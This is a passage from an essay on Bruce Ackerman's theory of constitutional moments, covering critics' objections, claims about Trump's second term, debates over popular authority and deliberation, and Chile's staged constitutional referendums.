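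Sherry doubted that it had lost. She described Kennedy as just as conservative as Bork, and by the time she wrote, the first President Bush had added David Souter and Clarence Thomas to the Court. She also found Bork an odd test case, because he accepted the New Deal. He wanted to reverse the Warren Court's later decisions, which Ackerman had not yet claimed the people had adopted.

Events soon undercut her view, and later his. In June 1992, a few months after her review appeared, Kennedy and Souter voted to preserve the core of the constitutional right to abortion, which Bork would have abolished. Bork's defeat then looked decisive. In 2022 a majority that included Thomas abolished the right, and the defeat began to look like a thirty-five-year delay. The votes cast in 1984 and 1987 stayed the same throughout, so a verdict on them that changes with later events cannot be a report of what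 the voters and senators decided.

Ackerman's own hypothetical example makes the problem worse, because in it a budget dispute determines whether the people had begun to change their constitution fifteen years earlier. Newt Gingrich shut down the government in the winter of 1995–96 to force through his Contract with America, and public opinion turned against him. Ackerman imagines that Gingrich had instead won that fight, taken the presidency in 1996 and spent a decade appointing justices who openly wanted to overturn the New Deal precedents. Reagan's election in 1980 would then have been the opening signal of a successful constitutional moment instead of a failed one.

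Still, Sherry's charge is too sweeping, as the last column of the table shows. Reagan's party never controlled the House, so Congress could not pass the kind of transforming statutes that Roosevelt and Johnson signed. This was clear the morning after the 1984 election. Observers can therefore promptly and fairly reliably rule out a movement that fails one of Ackerman's requirements. Confirming a constitutional moment takes much longer, because it depends on the behavior of people who have not yet acted.

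### The retreat from Reconstruction

A good test must reject events that look like successes but were not decisions of the people, as well as failed attempts. McConnell (1994), in *The Forgotten Constitutional Moment*, argues that Ackerman's test does not reject one such event, the abandonment of Reconstruction.

The end of Reconstruction fits uncomfortably well into Ackerman's five phases. In 1874, during a depression, the Republicans lost more than ninety seats and control of the House to Democrats who wanted the federal government out of Southern affairs. In 1876 the Democrat Samuel Tilden won a majority of the presidential popular vote. After a disputed electoral count, the Republican Rutherford Hayes took office and ordered the soldiers guarding the last two Republican governments in the South back to their barracks. The Supreme Court narrowed the federal power to protect Black citizens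 in 1876, and in 1883 it struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which had banned discrimination in inns and theaters. Democrats repealed most of the federal laws protecting Southern voters in 1894. The Republicans left the repeal in place when they regained power, and Ackerman looks for this kind of acquiescence by old opponents in the consolidating phase.

A lawyer who accepted both McConnell's history and Ackerman's theory would have to conclude that the courts were obliged to protect this settlement until the people changed it again. *Brown*, however admirable, would then have been a mistake in 1954, because the people had not yet done so.

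In *What's a Constitution for Anyway?*, Kramer (1996) reports that Ackerman's answer seems to be that the public was less intensely engaged in the other candidate periods. That is hard to maintain for 1876, when about 82 percent of eligible voters turned out, the highest rate in any American presidential election. Ackerman's requirement that opponents get a fair chance to organize provides a better answer. White paramilitary groups in Mississippi in 1875 and in South Carolina in 1876 threatened and killed Black Republicans to keep them from the polls, and a Senate committee took testimony on the Mississippi violence within a year. The fair-chance requirement is also awkward for Ackerman, because Congress used military rule to get the Fourteenth Amendment ratified. But it excludes the retreat from Reconstruction for a reason that people at the time could see.

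Kramer reports that McConnell thought as many as eleven episodes might satisfy Ackerman's criteria. Critics proposed others, including the election of 1832, when Andrew Jackson won a second term after vetoing the recharter of the national bank, and the election of 1976, after the Watergate scandal. Ackerman asks judges to combine the principles of each constitutional moment into one body of law, which is already hard with three. Kramer notes that with many more it would become impossibly difficult, and each set of principles would count for less.

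Klarman (1992), in *Constitutional Fact/Constitutional Fiction*, made a related criticism, as Kramer had before him, that Ackerman squeezes constitutional change into too few episodes. In their view, courts and politicians change the law in small, overlapping steps. The Supreme Court may transform criminal procedure for some years, turn to equality, then to the separation of powers, then back to equality, and lawyers come to take each change for granted. If most change happens this way, there is often no moment to recognize or date.

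Kramer later decided that he and the other critics had been unfair. Ackerman knows that the law changes constantly, and he names the Jacksonians and the women's suffrage movement as successful examples of constitutional politics on a smaller scale. He claims only that a few periods went much further, because a mobilized public chose the change deliberately. This answers the criticism that he ignores gradual change, but it makes recognition harder. An observer has to distinguish a large success from a middling one, and Ackerman's criteria give little guidance on where the line falls.

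The legal scholar Mark Tushnet offered the best defense of Ackerman's strict test for constitutional moments. In Kramer's summary, Tushnet justified the strictness as a precaution. Politicians constantly claim to speak for the people, so a rule that accepts only the clearest cases will miss some true claims but stop most of the false ones. Strict formalities for wills have a similar rationale. A court that refuses an unwitnessed will sometimes defeats the real wishes of the dead, but it also stops many forgeries that might otherwise be hard to detect.

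The defense works only if someone applies the strict conditions before the outcome is known. In *Living in a Constitutional Moment*, Tushnet (1996) asked whether the country was then going through such a moment. Republicans had taken Congress in 1994, and in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, the first time since the New Deal that it had found a law beyond Congress's power over commerce. By Kramer's account, Tushnet thought Ackerman's theory might best explain these events but did not make clear whether he approved of it. Kramer thought it was too soon for any theory to help, because whether *Lopez* was revolutionary would depend on what the Court made of it afterward. Both scholars knew the theory well, but neither could use it to reach a verdict at the time. By 2005, when the justices relied on the wheat case of 1942 to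 uphold a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew at home, it was clear that *Lopez* had not begun a revolution.

### Whether the voters have to know

McGinnis thinks voters, more than anyone else, need to recognize a constitutional moment, because people cannot make higher law without knowing that they are doing so. Schools teach that only Article V can change the Constitution, and Ackerman's alternative is so original that nearly everyone must have missed it.

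Voters need to know when they are being asked to support a constitutional change rather than a statute. A voter might back a statute, expecting that it can be repealed if it works badly, but refuse to put the same rule beyond the reach of later Congresses. If nobody tells her which she is supporting, her vote is evidence only of support for the statute. The Voting Rights Act shows how easily the two can be confused. Its official title called it an act to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which had banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, so a citizen who read the title could reasonably think that Congress was at last applying the existing Constitution. McGinnis shares this view, arguing on Law & Liberty that Black Americans suffered after Reconstruction because officials did not enforce the amendments, and that the amendments needed no updating.

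Ackerman replies that civics class teaches much less than McGinnis supposes, since surveys find that few Americans know the basic rules of their government. He argues that voters notice something fundamental is at stake when presidents, Congresses and courts fight over it in public, as they have since Thomas Jefferson claimed a popular mandate in 1800. He is right that a formal amendment can pass with little public notice. But his evidence of ignorance also weakens his own case, because people who do not know about Article V are even less likely to know that a series of elections can have the same effect. Ackerman shows that voters may have understood the subject of the dispute, but McGinnis asks for more than that. Voters also need to know the legal consequence of their vote, and it would be simple to tell them.

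### Ackerman's referendum

Ackerman's proposed reform would make a constitutional moment recognizable while it is happening by putting a second-term president's amendment to the voters at two successive presidential elections. In *Transformations* he called the procedure the Popular Sovereignty Initiative and kept the two-thirds vote in Congress from the 1991 version. The popular threshold changed the most, falling from three-fifths in 1991 to a simple majority by 1999.

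The procedure would remove most of the difficulties that his critics found in the history. Voters would know from the ballot that they were deciding whether to change the Constitution, and they would see the exact wording. Officials would count the votes against a number set in advance, so nobody would have to wait for the losers to give up. The timetable would also make it hard for one popular leader to carry a measure through. A president re-elected in 1936, for example, could have made a proposal in 1937, and the votes would have followed in 1940 and 1944. An ordinary two-term president would be leaving office at the first vote and would have been gone for four years by the second.

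This procedure would have classified the historical cases differently than Ackerman does. Roosevelt had the two-thirds he needed in both houses in 1937, but he would have had to ask separately about child labor, which was popular, and about general federal power over the economy, which was not. Reagan would have needed 290 votes in the House, where his party had 182 members. Johnson, if his 1964 victory counted as a re-election, would have put civil rights to the voters in 1968 and 1972. The result in California gives some reason to doubt that a housing measure would have reached three-fifths.

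The reform has two gaps. First, only a president could use it, so a movement to limit the presidency would have to wait for a president willing to propose those limits. Second, the reform might leave the informal route open. Sherry points out that Ackerman accepts the New Deal as a constitutional moment, so he cannot think a referendum is necessary. A president who lost the referendum could then appoint sympathetic justices, win another election and claim the people's authority anyway. The referendum would settle disputes only if everyone agreed in advance that no other route counted.

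A vote count also does not show how much thought went into the votes. To address this, Ackerman and the political scientist James Fishkin also proposed a national holiday two weeks before each presidential election, when citizens would meet in small groups and larger assemblies to hear opposing arguments (Cabrera y Rodríguez, 2026, *Rebuilding Democracy and the Rule of Law in the United States*). Fishkin's experiments suggest that people form better-informed opinions when they get balanced information and time to talk. If officials combined the holiday with the referendum, they could at least report how many voters had taken part in an organized debate before deciding, a figure that nobody has for 1788, 1866 or 1936.

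### Claims about 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term gave scholars another chance to apply the theory without hindsight. Within weeks of his inauguration, he had fired inspectors general, claimed a broad right not to spend money Congress had appropriated, and ordered an end to automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. In *Trump's power grab could provoke America's fourth great constitutional rupture* (2025), a New York Times column that ran under that title in The Salt Lake Tribune, Noah Millman asked whether this was the next constitutional moment or a slide into one-man rule. He thought neither the scale of the changes nor their illegality could settle the question, since the founders and the Reconstruction Congress had also broken rules. He asked Trump's supporters to say what they meant to build before they tore anything down, in effect asking them to meet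 Ackerman's proposal stage.

Some of Trump's defenders claimed that a constitutional moment was under way, according to emptywheel, a blog that rejects the claim. Two law professors, Jedediah Britton-Purdy and David Pozen, wrote an essay on how to understand the period. Persuasion's *No, Trump 2.0. Is Not Normal Constitutional Evolution* raises the possibility, among others, of a rare but legitimate burst of constitutional change to the right after nearly a century of movement to the left. The legal blogger Althouse (2025) suspected that law professors say "constitutional moment" when something disruptive is going on and they like it. Her suspicion is a fair warning about everyone who borrows the phrase from Ackerman, but it is unfair to Ackerman himself, who has denied the label to very energetic movements and has never denied it to the Founding, which protected slavery.

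Keith Whittington, a political scientist at Yale Law School, gave a more careful judgment about eight months into the term. In *Is Donald Trump a Reconstructive President?* (Goldsmith), an interview with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, he compared Trump with Jefferson, Jackson, Lincoln and Roosevelt, who each remade the country's politics and challenged the courts' reading of the Constitution. He thought it plausible that Trump wanted to join them but too early to know whether he would. Trump had nothing like their electoral support or congressional majorities. Goldsmith added that almost all of the program consisted of executive orders, whereas Roosevelt had passed laws. Whittington also found it unclear what kind of society the new presidential power was supposed to serve. But he noted that the New Deal's purposes were also unclear at first, so vagueness in the first year does not prove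 much.

Ackerman almost certainly does not regard Trump's 2024 victory as a constitutional moment. That November he published a column titled "Trump Won, but Trumpism Did Not." Project Syndicate's *Bruce Ackerman* page summarizes his prediction that Trump's agenda would falter as Republicans in Congress began to worry about the midterm elections. In March 2026 he lectured in Mexico City on how to rebuild democracy and the rule of law after Trump, and he would not describe a decision of the people in those terms. According to Cabrera y Rodríguez, Ackerman warned in 2010 that presidents would increasingly claim a popular mandate as an excuse to bypass Congress.

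This is somewhat awkward for Ackerman, because his theory gives such presidents a respectable justification. He predicted in 2014 that the next great movement would follow the precedents of the New Deal and the civil rights era and ignore Article V. He argues in his defense that, under those precedents, a movement must win more than one election, and he dismissed comparisons with leaders who claim authority from a single moment of acclamation. By that standard, the claim that 2025 was a constitutional moment was weak from the start. Trump had won slightly less than half of the popular vote, his party had a House majority of five, and Congress had not enacted most of what he was doing.

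Democrats then won the midterms of November 2026. Hamilton (2026), in *Re-Constituting the Constitutional Order Following the 2026 Midterms*, reads the result as an emphatic rejection of tyranny and as proof that nobody can transform the American system without a formal amendment. But she also lists corruption, the cost of living, a loss of decency and an unpopular war among the things voters wanted fixed. A vote cast in anger about prices in 2026 is no better evidence of support for the old constitution than a vote cast in approval of the recovery in 1936 was of support for a new one. Ackerman's theory supports a narrower conclusion. It requires a movement that claims to speak for the people to keep winning while its opponents campaign against it, and this movement lost the first national election after it began.

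## Why should a decision that passes the stages bind anyone?

Suppose everyone agreed that a movement had passed every stage. Most citizens had followed the argument for years, opponents had campaigned freely and lost, and every voter had known that the Constitution was at stake. Ackerman would take the result as evidence of what the people think after serious argument. He would also say that it binds judges, officials and the citizens who voted no as fundamental law until a later movement reverses it.

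The authority claim does not follow from the evidence claim. A perfect opinion poll would show a government what people think, yet nobody believes that the minority in a poll has a duty to obey the majority. The philosopher David Estlund calls a similar mistake the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that does not entitle her to decide what you eat. Ackerman's critics often attack both claims in the same article. It matters which one an argument damages, because someone who only wants to find out what a people thinks does not need the authority claim.

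### How much did the people decide?

Sandalow thought slow evolution explained the modern American state better than great popular decisions did. Slow evolution can also explain why that state deserves respect. He argued that successful institutions develop without a comprehensive plan, as each generation uses what it inherits, alters it to solve new problems and passes on what works. On this view, a constitution has authority for much the same reason as an old and useful custom, and no single generation needs to have voted for it.

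David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has worked out this position most fully. He describes a "small-c constitution" of precedents, traditions and understandings that operates alongside the written one. In a 2001 article in the Harvard Law Review, he argued that even formal amendments matter less than lawyers suppose. The child labor amendment failed, but Congress gained the power to regulate child labor anyway in 1941. The Equal Rights Amendment fell three states short of ratification in 1982, but the Supreme Court still struck down most laws that treated men and women differently. If the law ends up the same whether an amendment passes or fails, the decisive vote may have had little effect.

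Ackerman calls this outlook "Burkean," after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, and objects that it leaves ordinary citizens with little to do except accept what lawyers and judges work out. Strauss's own example also helps Ackerman. Congress gained power over child labor because a president who had won three elections had replaced most of the Court, which was not a gradual change. The gradualists have shown that the law can change fundamentally without a popular decision, though not that such decisions never happen. So nobody can infer a popular decision from the state of the law afterward, which weakens the evidence claim.

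Kramer grants that constitutional moments happen, and even that they amend the Constitution, but he objects to how Ackerman then uses them. For Ackerman, each moment creates a "constitutional regime," a set of broad principles that judges should apply across all constitutional law. Reconstruction stood for freedom and equality, and judges could plausibly extend those principles to freedom of contract and so to *Lochner*. The New Deal stood for active government, which on Ackerman's reading required judges to rethink equality and personal autonomy too. That rethinking leads to *Brown* and to *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 decision that protected married couples' use of contraceptives.

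Nobody asked the voters of 1936 about school segregation or contraceptives. Kramer points out that the people never enact the broad principles judges draw from such votes, or even debate them as general principles. Judges take an idea that suited one set of problems and apply it to others, with no reason to expect it to work there. Ackerman justifies this way of reading the Constitution by arguing that it encourages private citizenship, since people will make the occasional great effort if they know it will count. Kramer thinks private citizenship is worth encouraging but sees no reason to rank it above all of a constitution's other purposes. I find no good answer to Kramer in Ackerman's account. The stages can show that the public approved old-age pensions after long argument, but not that it approved whatever a judge later derives from that decision.

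Kramer also doubts that the authority claim makes much practical difference. The Court already gives way after enough elections, so calling the result an amendment only relabels it. Judges also find ways around written amendments, as they did for decades with the Fourteenth. Barnett thinks the label matters a great deal, because once the New Deal counts as an amendment, a later Court can no more say that the justices of 1937 misread the Constitution than it could give California a third senator. Both may be right, since the label would do little to restrain judges who wanted to evade it but would give everyone else an argument that the question was closed.

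### Only the agreed procedure

Formalists hold that a constitution can change only through the procedure it lays down, no matter how many people want the change or how hard they have thought about it. Laurence Tribe of Harvard, Henry Monaghan of Columbia, and McGinnis with his co-author Michael Rappaport defend this view on different grounds.

Tribe and Ackerman disagreed over a trade agreement. The Constitution lets a president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38. That fell short of two-thirds, but it was enough because Congress was passing the agreement as an ordinary statute. Ackerman and the legal scholar David Golove defended the practice in 1995. They argued that toward the end of the Second World War the public wanted to stop a minority of senators from wrecking the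 peace, as a minority had after the First. The House voted for an amendment to let simple majorities of both houses approve treaties, and the Senate accepted the practice without the amendment. Tribe answered that the text sets out one way to make treaties and one way to amend the Constitution, and that the two-thirds rule protects nobody if suggestive history can add another way.

Because Americans ratified the Constitution state by state, Monaghan denies that a single national people stood behind it with a lawmaking power that Article V left untouched. In *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013), McGinnis and Rappaport claim that supermajority rules tend to produce good constitutional provisions, because a provision needs support from both parties and nobody can know whom an entrenched rule will favor decades later. They argue that this benefit is lost when judges update the Constitution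 by other means.

Barnett borrows the most practical argument against informal amendment from contract law. In 1941 Lon Fuller, a Harvard contracts scholar, argued that formalities such as signatures and seals provide evidence of an agreement, make people pause before committing themselves, and give them a recognized way to get a legal result, so that a court need not guess what they meant. Later writers added that putting a deal in writing forces the parties to settle details they would otherwise leave vague. Barnett thinks an informal amendment loses all these benefits. Because evidence is one of them, the argument weakens both of Ackerman's claims.

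Article V works well for giving notice but poorly for measuring opinion, because it counts states and not people. In the 2020 census, the thirteen least populous states held about 4.4 percent of the population, yet they could block an amendment that everyone else wanted. The thirty-eight least populous held about 40 percent and could ratify an amendment that most Americans opposed, if the House were willing to propose it or the states forced a convention.

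Formalists also have to explain why they accept a Constitution whose framers ignored the amending rule of their day. Barnett answers that replacing a regime differs from amending one while claiming to stay inside it. The framers sent their plan to special conventions, so everyone could see that they were asking for something new, whereas the New Dealers told voters that their laws were consistent with the existing Constitution. The distinction is fair, but it depends on whether the public had notice of the change, which is a much weaker requirement than obedience to Article V. McGinnis and Rappaport have a similar difficulty. If Article V deserves obedience because it produces good provisions, then a different procedure that did equally well would deserve it too, and Ackerman could offer his double referendum as a candidate.

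### Whether a majority is enough

Amar objects from the other direction, arguing in the Columbia Law Review in 1994 that a simple majority of American voters may lawfully amend the Constitution. Congress would have to call a convention if a majority of voters petitioned for one, and a majority of voters could then ratify what the convention proposed. In his reading, Article V limits only what the government may do without consulting the people. The state conventions of 1787–88 ratified the Constitution by simple majorities, regardless of what their states' constitutions required for amendments. Amar expects voters and delegates to deliberate, but he does not require a movement to win several elections or wait for a hostile Court to give way.

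A theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 helps to explain the appeal of this view. Consider a choice between two options and impose three conditions on the voting rule:

- It treats all voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing.
- It treats both options alike, so that neither wins by default.
- It responds to changes of mind, so that if the options are tied and one voter moves toward an option, that option wins.

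Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. A 60 percent requirement violates the condition that the options be treated alike, because 41 people who like the present constitution can defeat 59 who don't. Ackerman's stages violate it too, since a reforming majority must win at every stage while its opponents need to win only once.

Ackerman breaks that condition deliberately, to protect an earlier public's decision, and May's theorem concerns one electorate choosing at one time. But this defense covers only the parts of the constitution that an earlier public debated and adopted. It gives no special reason to hold today's majority to a rule that judges arrived at gradually, without deliberately choosing it, or that a legislature passed with little attention.

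Amar therefore does not dispute the claim about evidence, but he requires less for a decision to have authority. If he is right, a well-informed majority that the courts outlast still had the right to prevail, and its failure at the ratification stage shows only that it was weak. Michelman (1998), in *Brennan and Democracy*, classes Amar among the "populists," who care about the self-government of a people taken as a single agent. Explaining why a majority may act for everyone is moderately hard for populists and much harder for anyone who thinks the self-government of each person is what ultimately matters.

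### Consent, one person at a time

Barnett argues that in a group of three, two people cannot consent on behalf of the third unless she has made them her agents. In his view, the same is true of a larger group, even if its members mobilize and argue for ten years. "The people" as a whole never speak, because only some of them ever vote for anything, and their votes cannot bind the rest.

Barnett instead treats each individual as sovereign. Since no government obtains everyone's express consent, he asks what everyone could be presumed to have accepted, and concludes that nobody would knowingly give up their fundamental rights. A law therefore binds in conscience, even without consent, if it is necessary to protect the rights of others and does not violate the rights of those who must obey it. A constitution is legitimate when its procedures give good assurance that laws will meet this standard.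 Barnett finds this idea of individual sovereignty in *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), in which the Supreme Court let a citizen of another state sue Georgia and Justice James Wilson wrote that the sovereign "must be found in the man."

Ackerman (2014) replied that Americans had repudiated *Chisholm* almost at once by adopting the Eleventh Amendment, and that relying on it to define popular sovereignty was like relying on *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, to define citizenship. Barnett answered that the amendment's words only stop certain lawsuits against states and do not address the theory of sovereignty. Barnett's answer is stronger, but the exchange settles little because the argument about consent does not depend on *Chisholm*.

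The main weakness in Barnett's position is that people disagree about what their fundamental rights are. Some think a minimum-wage law violates freedom of contract, and others think it protects workers from exploitation. Someone has to decide, and the decision will bind people who did not consent to it and who sincerely believe it violates their rights. Barnett can limit what majorities do, but he still needs a procedure for settling disputes about those limits.

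His argument seriously weakens the claim that passing the stages gives a decision authority, but it barely affects the claim that passing them is evidence of considered popular will. A person who thinks "We the People" is a fiction can still believe that, after long argument, two-thirds of American adults favor a certain change. She only has to reject the inference from "most of us think so" to "all of us have agreed."

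### The rule that comes before the rule

Suppose someone accepts that the people should make their own fundamental law. Michelman shows that trouble follows within a few steps:

1. To make law together, people need a procedure that settles who votes, how large a majority must be, and what counts as a fair debate.
2. Those rules are themselves among the most important laws a country has, so the people should make them too.
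3. To make them, the people need a further procedure, with rules of its own.
4. The same is true of that procedure, and so on without end.

No procedure can establish its own fitness to decide. Ackerman can't justify his stages by putting them to a vote, because someone would first have to decide what kind of vote is sufficient. If the vote itself had to pass the stages, the argument would be circular. He can't justify them by American history either. Americans may have accepted several changes made this way, but concluding that such changes deserve obedience requires a further principle that the history does not supply.

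Deciding who counts as the people raises the same difficulty. In *Reconstituting We the People*, Gowder argues that theorists cannot justify law without democracy, and cannot justify any particular membership of the people without law. The electorate of 1868 included Black men in the South because Congress had enfranchised them, and an electorate without them would have answered differently. Gowder draws on Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, to argue that a country can escape this circularity if it really does include everyone as equals.

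In a Boston Review essay on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Michelman gives an example that bears on Ackerman's third stage. Some people think a fair public debate requires a ban on racist speech, because it drives its targets out of the discussion. Others think a ban would make the debate unfair. If only a fair debate can legitimately settle questions of fundamental law, a country would have to settle the dispute over the ban before it could hold the debate meant to settle it. Ackerman requires that opponents get a fair chance to organize, so he would face the same problem with disputes over campaign spending or who may speak on television.

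The regress is a serious problem for the authority of every constitution, including the one formalists defend. Article V cannot authorize itself. Legal philosophers have usually followed H. L. A. Hart in saying that the chain ends in the fact that officials and citizens already accept some rule for recognizing law. Any test agreed in advance, including one for revocation, could rely on nothing more than this acceptance. Acceptance may be enough for a legal system to work, but it does not show that anyone who rejects the rule is wrong to do so. Michelman himself asks instead whether a person can in good conscience support a system when reasonable people disagree irreparably about what justice requires of it. Kuo argues that even this approach, which looks to the present, presupposes a people that remains the same people over time.

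This objection has almost no force against the claim that passing the stages is evidence of considered popular will. You can test a thermometer by comparing it with others or putting it in boiling water. Historians can similarly check what an election showed about opinion against polls, letters and later conduct, as Leuchtenburg and Cushman did for 1936. Those checks are imperfect, but they don't depend on whether the election had any authority.

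### What deliberation adds

Ackerman gives extra weight to decisions that follow long argument, and he needs a reason for this beyond admiration for public-spirited citizens. The title of Schauer's (1992) review of Ackerman's first volume, *Deliberating About Deliberation*, refers to the part of the theory that most needs examining. Ackerman has to explain what a year of argument adds to a majority's decision that a larger majority would not.

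One answer is that argument makes people more likely to be right. Levinson (2014), in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution*, asks why anyone should respect popular judgments if they are no better than the judgments of a few, or than flipping a coin. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority is more reliable. If a question has a right answer and each of 1,001 voters independently has a 52 percent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters, it will almost never be wrong. If each voter's chance is 48 percent, the majority will be wrong just as often, and adding voters makes it more likely to be wrong. So if argument raises the typical voter from slightly worse than chance to slightly better, a majority that was usually wrong becomes usually right, which adding voters could not achieve.

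This defense of deliberation depends on demanding assumptions. Voters in a mass movement follow the same leaders and read the same newspapers, so they do not judge independently and tend to make the same mistakes. Many constitutional questions are partly about values, so it is unclear what it would mean to answer them correctly. A longer argument can make people worse judges if one side has most of the money or is willing to lie. The defense is plausible for some questions, such as whether a central bank prevents panics, and weak for others.

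Passing the stages is at best evidence that a decision is correct, and that alone does not make the decision binding. In Estlund's example, a doctor may know what people should eat without having the authority to decide their meals. *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that a procedure has authority if it tends to do better than chance and if every reasonable point of view could accept it as the way to decide. The second condition is the hard one for Ackerman, because the people who lose must also be able to accept the stages.

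That suggests another reason to value deliberation: it shows respect for the losers. They got to make their case, and the winners had to answer it. Lupia and Norton add that deliberation can legitimize a decision only if participants enter as equals and can state their views on equal terms. The Founding fails that test badly. So does the civil rights era in the counties where Black Southerners could not vote until 1965, but that failure damages the result less because the excluded people were on the winning side.

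### When the people choose badly

In *Foundations*, Ackerman imagines an amendment that makes Christianity the state religion and forbids the public worship of other gods. He writes that if the American people properly adopted it, a judge would have a duty to uphold it. Levinson, who is sympathetic to Ackerman, thinks this follows from taking popular sovereignty seriously, and that a judge who could not accept the amendment should resign rather than pretend the Constitution meant something else. He also compares popular sovereignty to divine command. If something is good because God commands it, the command is no evidence that it meets an independent standard of goodness, and the same is true if something is right because the people say so.

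Several critics raised the problem in a 1994 symposium on *Foundations* in the journal *Ethics*. Miriam and William Galston pointed to the Declaration of Independence, whose signers held that governments exist to secure natural rights and lose legitimacy if they fail to. Don Herzog argued that a decision cannot count as democratic unless people already have certain rights. Ackerman's reply, "Rooted Cosmopolitanism," conceded that the people's unlimited power is hard to defend in strictly moral terms. He defended it as a premise of the American Constitution, which "has coexisted peacefully with grievous injustice" since the Founding.

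Kramer calls Ackerman's reply "a clumsy sort of pragmatism," and doubts that a period ending in the Civil War was peaceful coexistence. Even if the country has often been unjust, he asks, why should it follow that any injustice a mobilized majority chooses is legitimate? The reply does show that an American judge cannot treat a law as invalid merely because it is unjust, but this is a narrower claim about legal duty. Ackerman's history of injustice does not give a Jewish or Muslim citizen who loses the right to worship in public any moral reason to obey.

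The dispute over busing makes it harder to be sure how firmly Ackerman holds the principle. In the early 1970s, federal courts ordered cities to bus children between neighborhoods to integrate schools. Gallup found 76 percent of Americans against busing and 18 percent in favor, and the issue helped Nixon win his 1972 landslide. Ackerman describes the popular mobilization in detail and then treats it as the fading of the civil rights movement. Barnett accuses him of building a ratchet that lets the people remove limits on government but never add them. Ackerman has a decent answer, which is that opponents of busing did not complete the stages, and the House rejected an anti-busing amendment in 1979. But he would have to accept that they might have succeeded.

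Strauss (2014) traces the tension to the Constitution itself, which makes the people the final authority but also protects minorities from them. Donnelly (2020), in *Popular Constitutional Argument*, offers one response, proposing that judges treat the people's considered judgments as one source of law alongside text, history and precedent. A judge would then weigh strong evidence of settled public opinion without being bound by it. Donnelly admits that judges could abuse the method by reading their own preferences into public opinion. They can do the same with text and history, but "the people" is vaguer than either.

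Ackerman also has a better answer than the one he gave in *Ethics*. In a passage of *Foundations* that Barnett admires, he writes that a constitution needs to be "good enough" to deserve conscientious support. It must have some moral achievements behind it, offer reasonably fair ways to resolve disputes, and leave the future open to popular movements. This standard makes authority conditional, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a judge must uphold whatever the people properly adopt. A country that banned religious minorities from worshipping in public might still settle its tax disputes fairly, but it might deserve less loyalty than it did before the ban.

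Herzog's point then implies a limit that Ackerman could accept within his own theory. The stages are met only if opponents have a fair chance to organize. A majority that used its victory to silence them would remove the only way a later public could reverse its decision. The losers have some reason to accept the result because they can try again, and they lose their best reason if the decision takes that chance away.

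## What happened when other countries remade their constitutions in stages?

Ackerman's critics have mostly tested his stages against American history, but other countries have since tried something similar. Chile asked its voters about a new constitution three times between 2020 and 2023, on a timetable politicians designed for the purpose. Hungary's governing party, by contrast, adopted a new constitution in 2011 without a referendum.

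### Why countries write constitutions at bad times

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, described the basic difficulty in "Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process" (1995). A constitution has to serve people for a long time, so the people drafting it should work in calm conditions and argue impartially. But demand for a new constitution usually follows a revolution, a lost war, an economic collapse or the end of colonial rule, when calm, impartial argument is harder because people are angry or frightened and politicians can threaten one another with crowds or soldiers.

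Elster thought careful procedure could reduce the harm. He wanted a specially elected assembly, because an ordinary legislature would be tempted to give itself too much power. He wanted a mix of closed and open meetings, because delegates play to the crowd in public and trade favors in private. He also wanted a referendum on the finished text. He even raised the idea of waiting many years before the constitution took effect, so that the drafters could not easily tell whom it would benefit.

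In *The Future of Liberal Revolution* (1992), Ackerman gave Eastern European reformers nearly the opposite advice, telling them to write their constitutions quickly, before the chance passed. He had a point, since a country that waits for calm may find that nobody cares about the constitution any more. A staged process is meant to satisfy both men. The crisis starts it, and later votes test whether support has outlasted the anger.

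### Chile's three votes

In October 2019 Chile's government raised subway fares in Santiago by less than ten US cents. Within days, huge and sometimes violent crowds were protesting about pensions, health care and inequality, and many of them demanded a new constitution. *Chile's Failed Attempt to Get a New Constitution* (Couso, 2024) attributes this demand to the existing constitution, which General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had imposed in 1980 and which protected private pensions and private health care from later majorities. Pinochet's legal adviser, Jaime Guzmán, had written in 1979 that the constitution should leave his opponents a range of choices "small enough to make the opposite extremely difficult."

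Most of the parties agreed on a way out within a month, and Congress amended the old constitution to authorize its own replacement. The process had three steps:

1. An "entry" referendum would ask whether Chileans wanted a new constitution, and what kind of body should write it.
2. Voters would elect a convention, which would have up to a year to write a draft and would need two-thirds of its members to approve each clause.
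3. An "exit" referendum would accept or reject the whole text.

Voting was voluntary in the first two steps and compulsory in the third. Newspapers reported percentages of valid votes only, so the last two columns of this table show the same results as approximate shares of everyone on the electoral roll.

| Vote | Turnout | For | Against | For, of all registered voters | Against, of all registered voters |
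|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020: should Chile have a new constitution? | 51% | 78% | 22% | 40% | 11% |
| September 2022: the convention's draft | 86% | 38% | 62% | 32% | 52% |
| December 2023: the second draft | 84% | 44% | 56% | 36% | 45% |

The figures for the first two votes come from *How do constitution-making processes fail?* (Verdugo and García-Huidobro, 2023). The result of the third vote comes from Resumen's *Chile Rejects Conservative Constitution*. The turnout for that vote, as announced by the head of the electoral service, comes from Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Servel oficializa cifras preliminares del plebiscito constitucional y destaca participación ciudadana* (2023).

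Chileans elected the convention in May 2021. Independents won about two-thirds of its 155 seats, and left-wing groups together held more than the two-thirds they needed to approve clauses. The right won less than a quarter. In the congressional elections that November, the right recovered its usual share of the vote. José Antonio Kast, well to the right of the traditional parties, also led the first round of the presidential race before losing the runoff to the left-wing Gabriel Boric. Boric then warned the convention against writing a partisan text. Couso reports that most of its leaders assumed the November result was an exception and that their own election had opened a new historical period.

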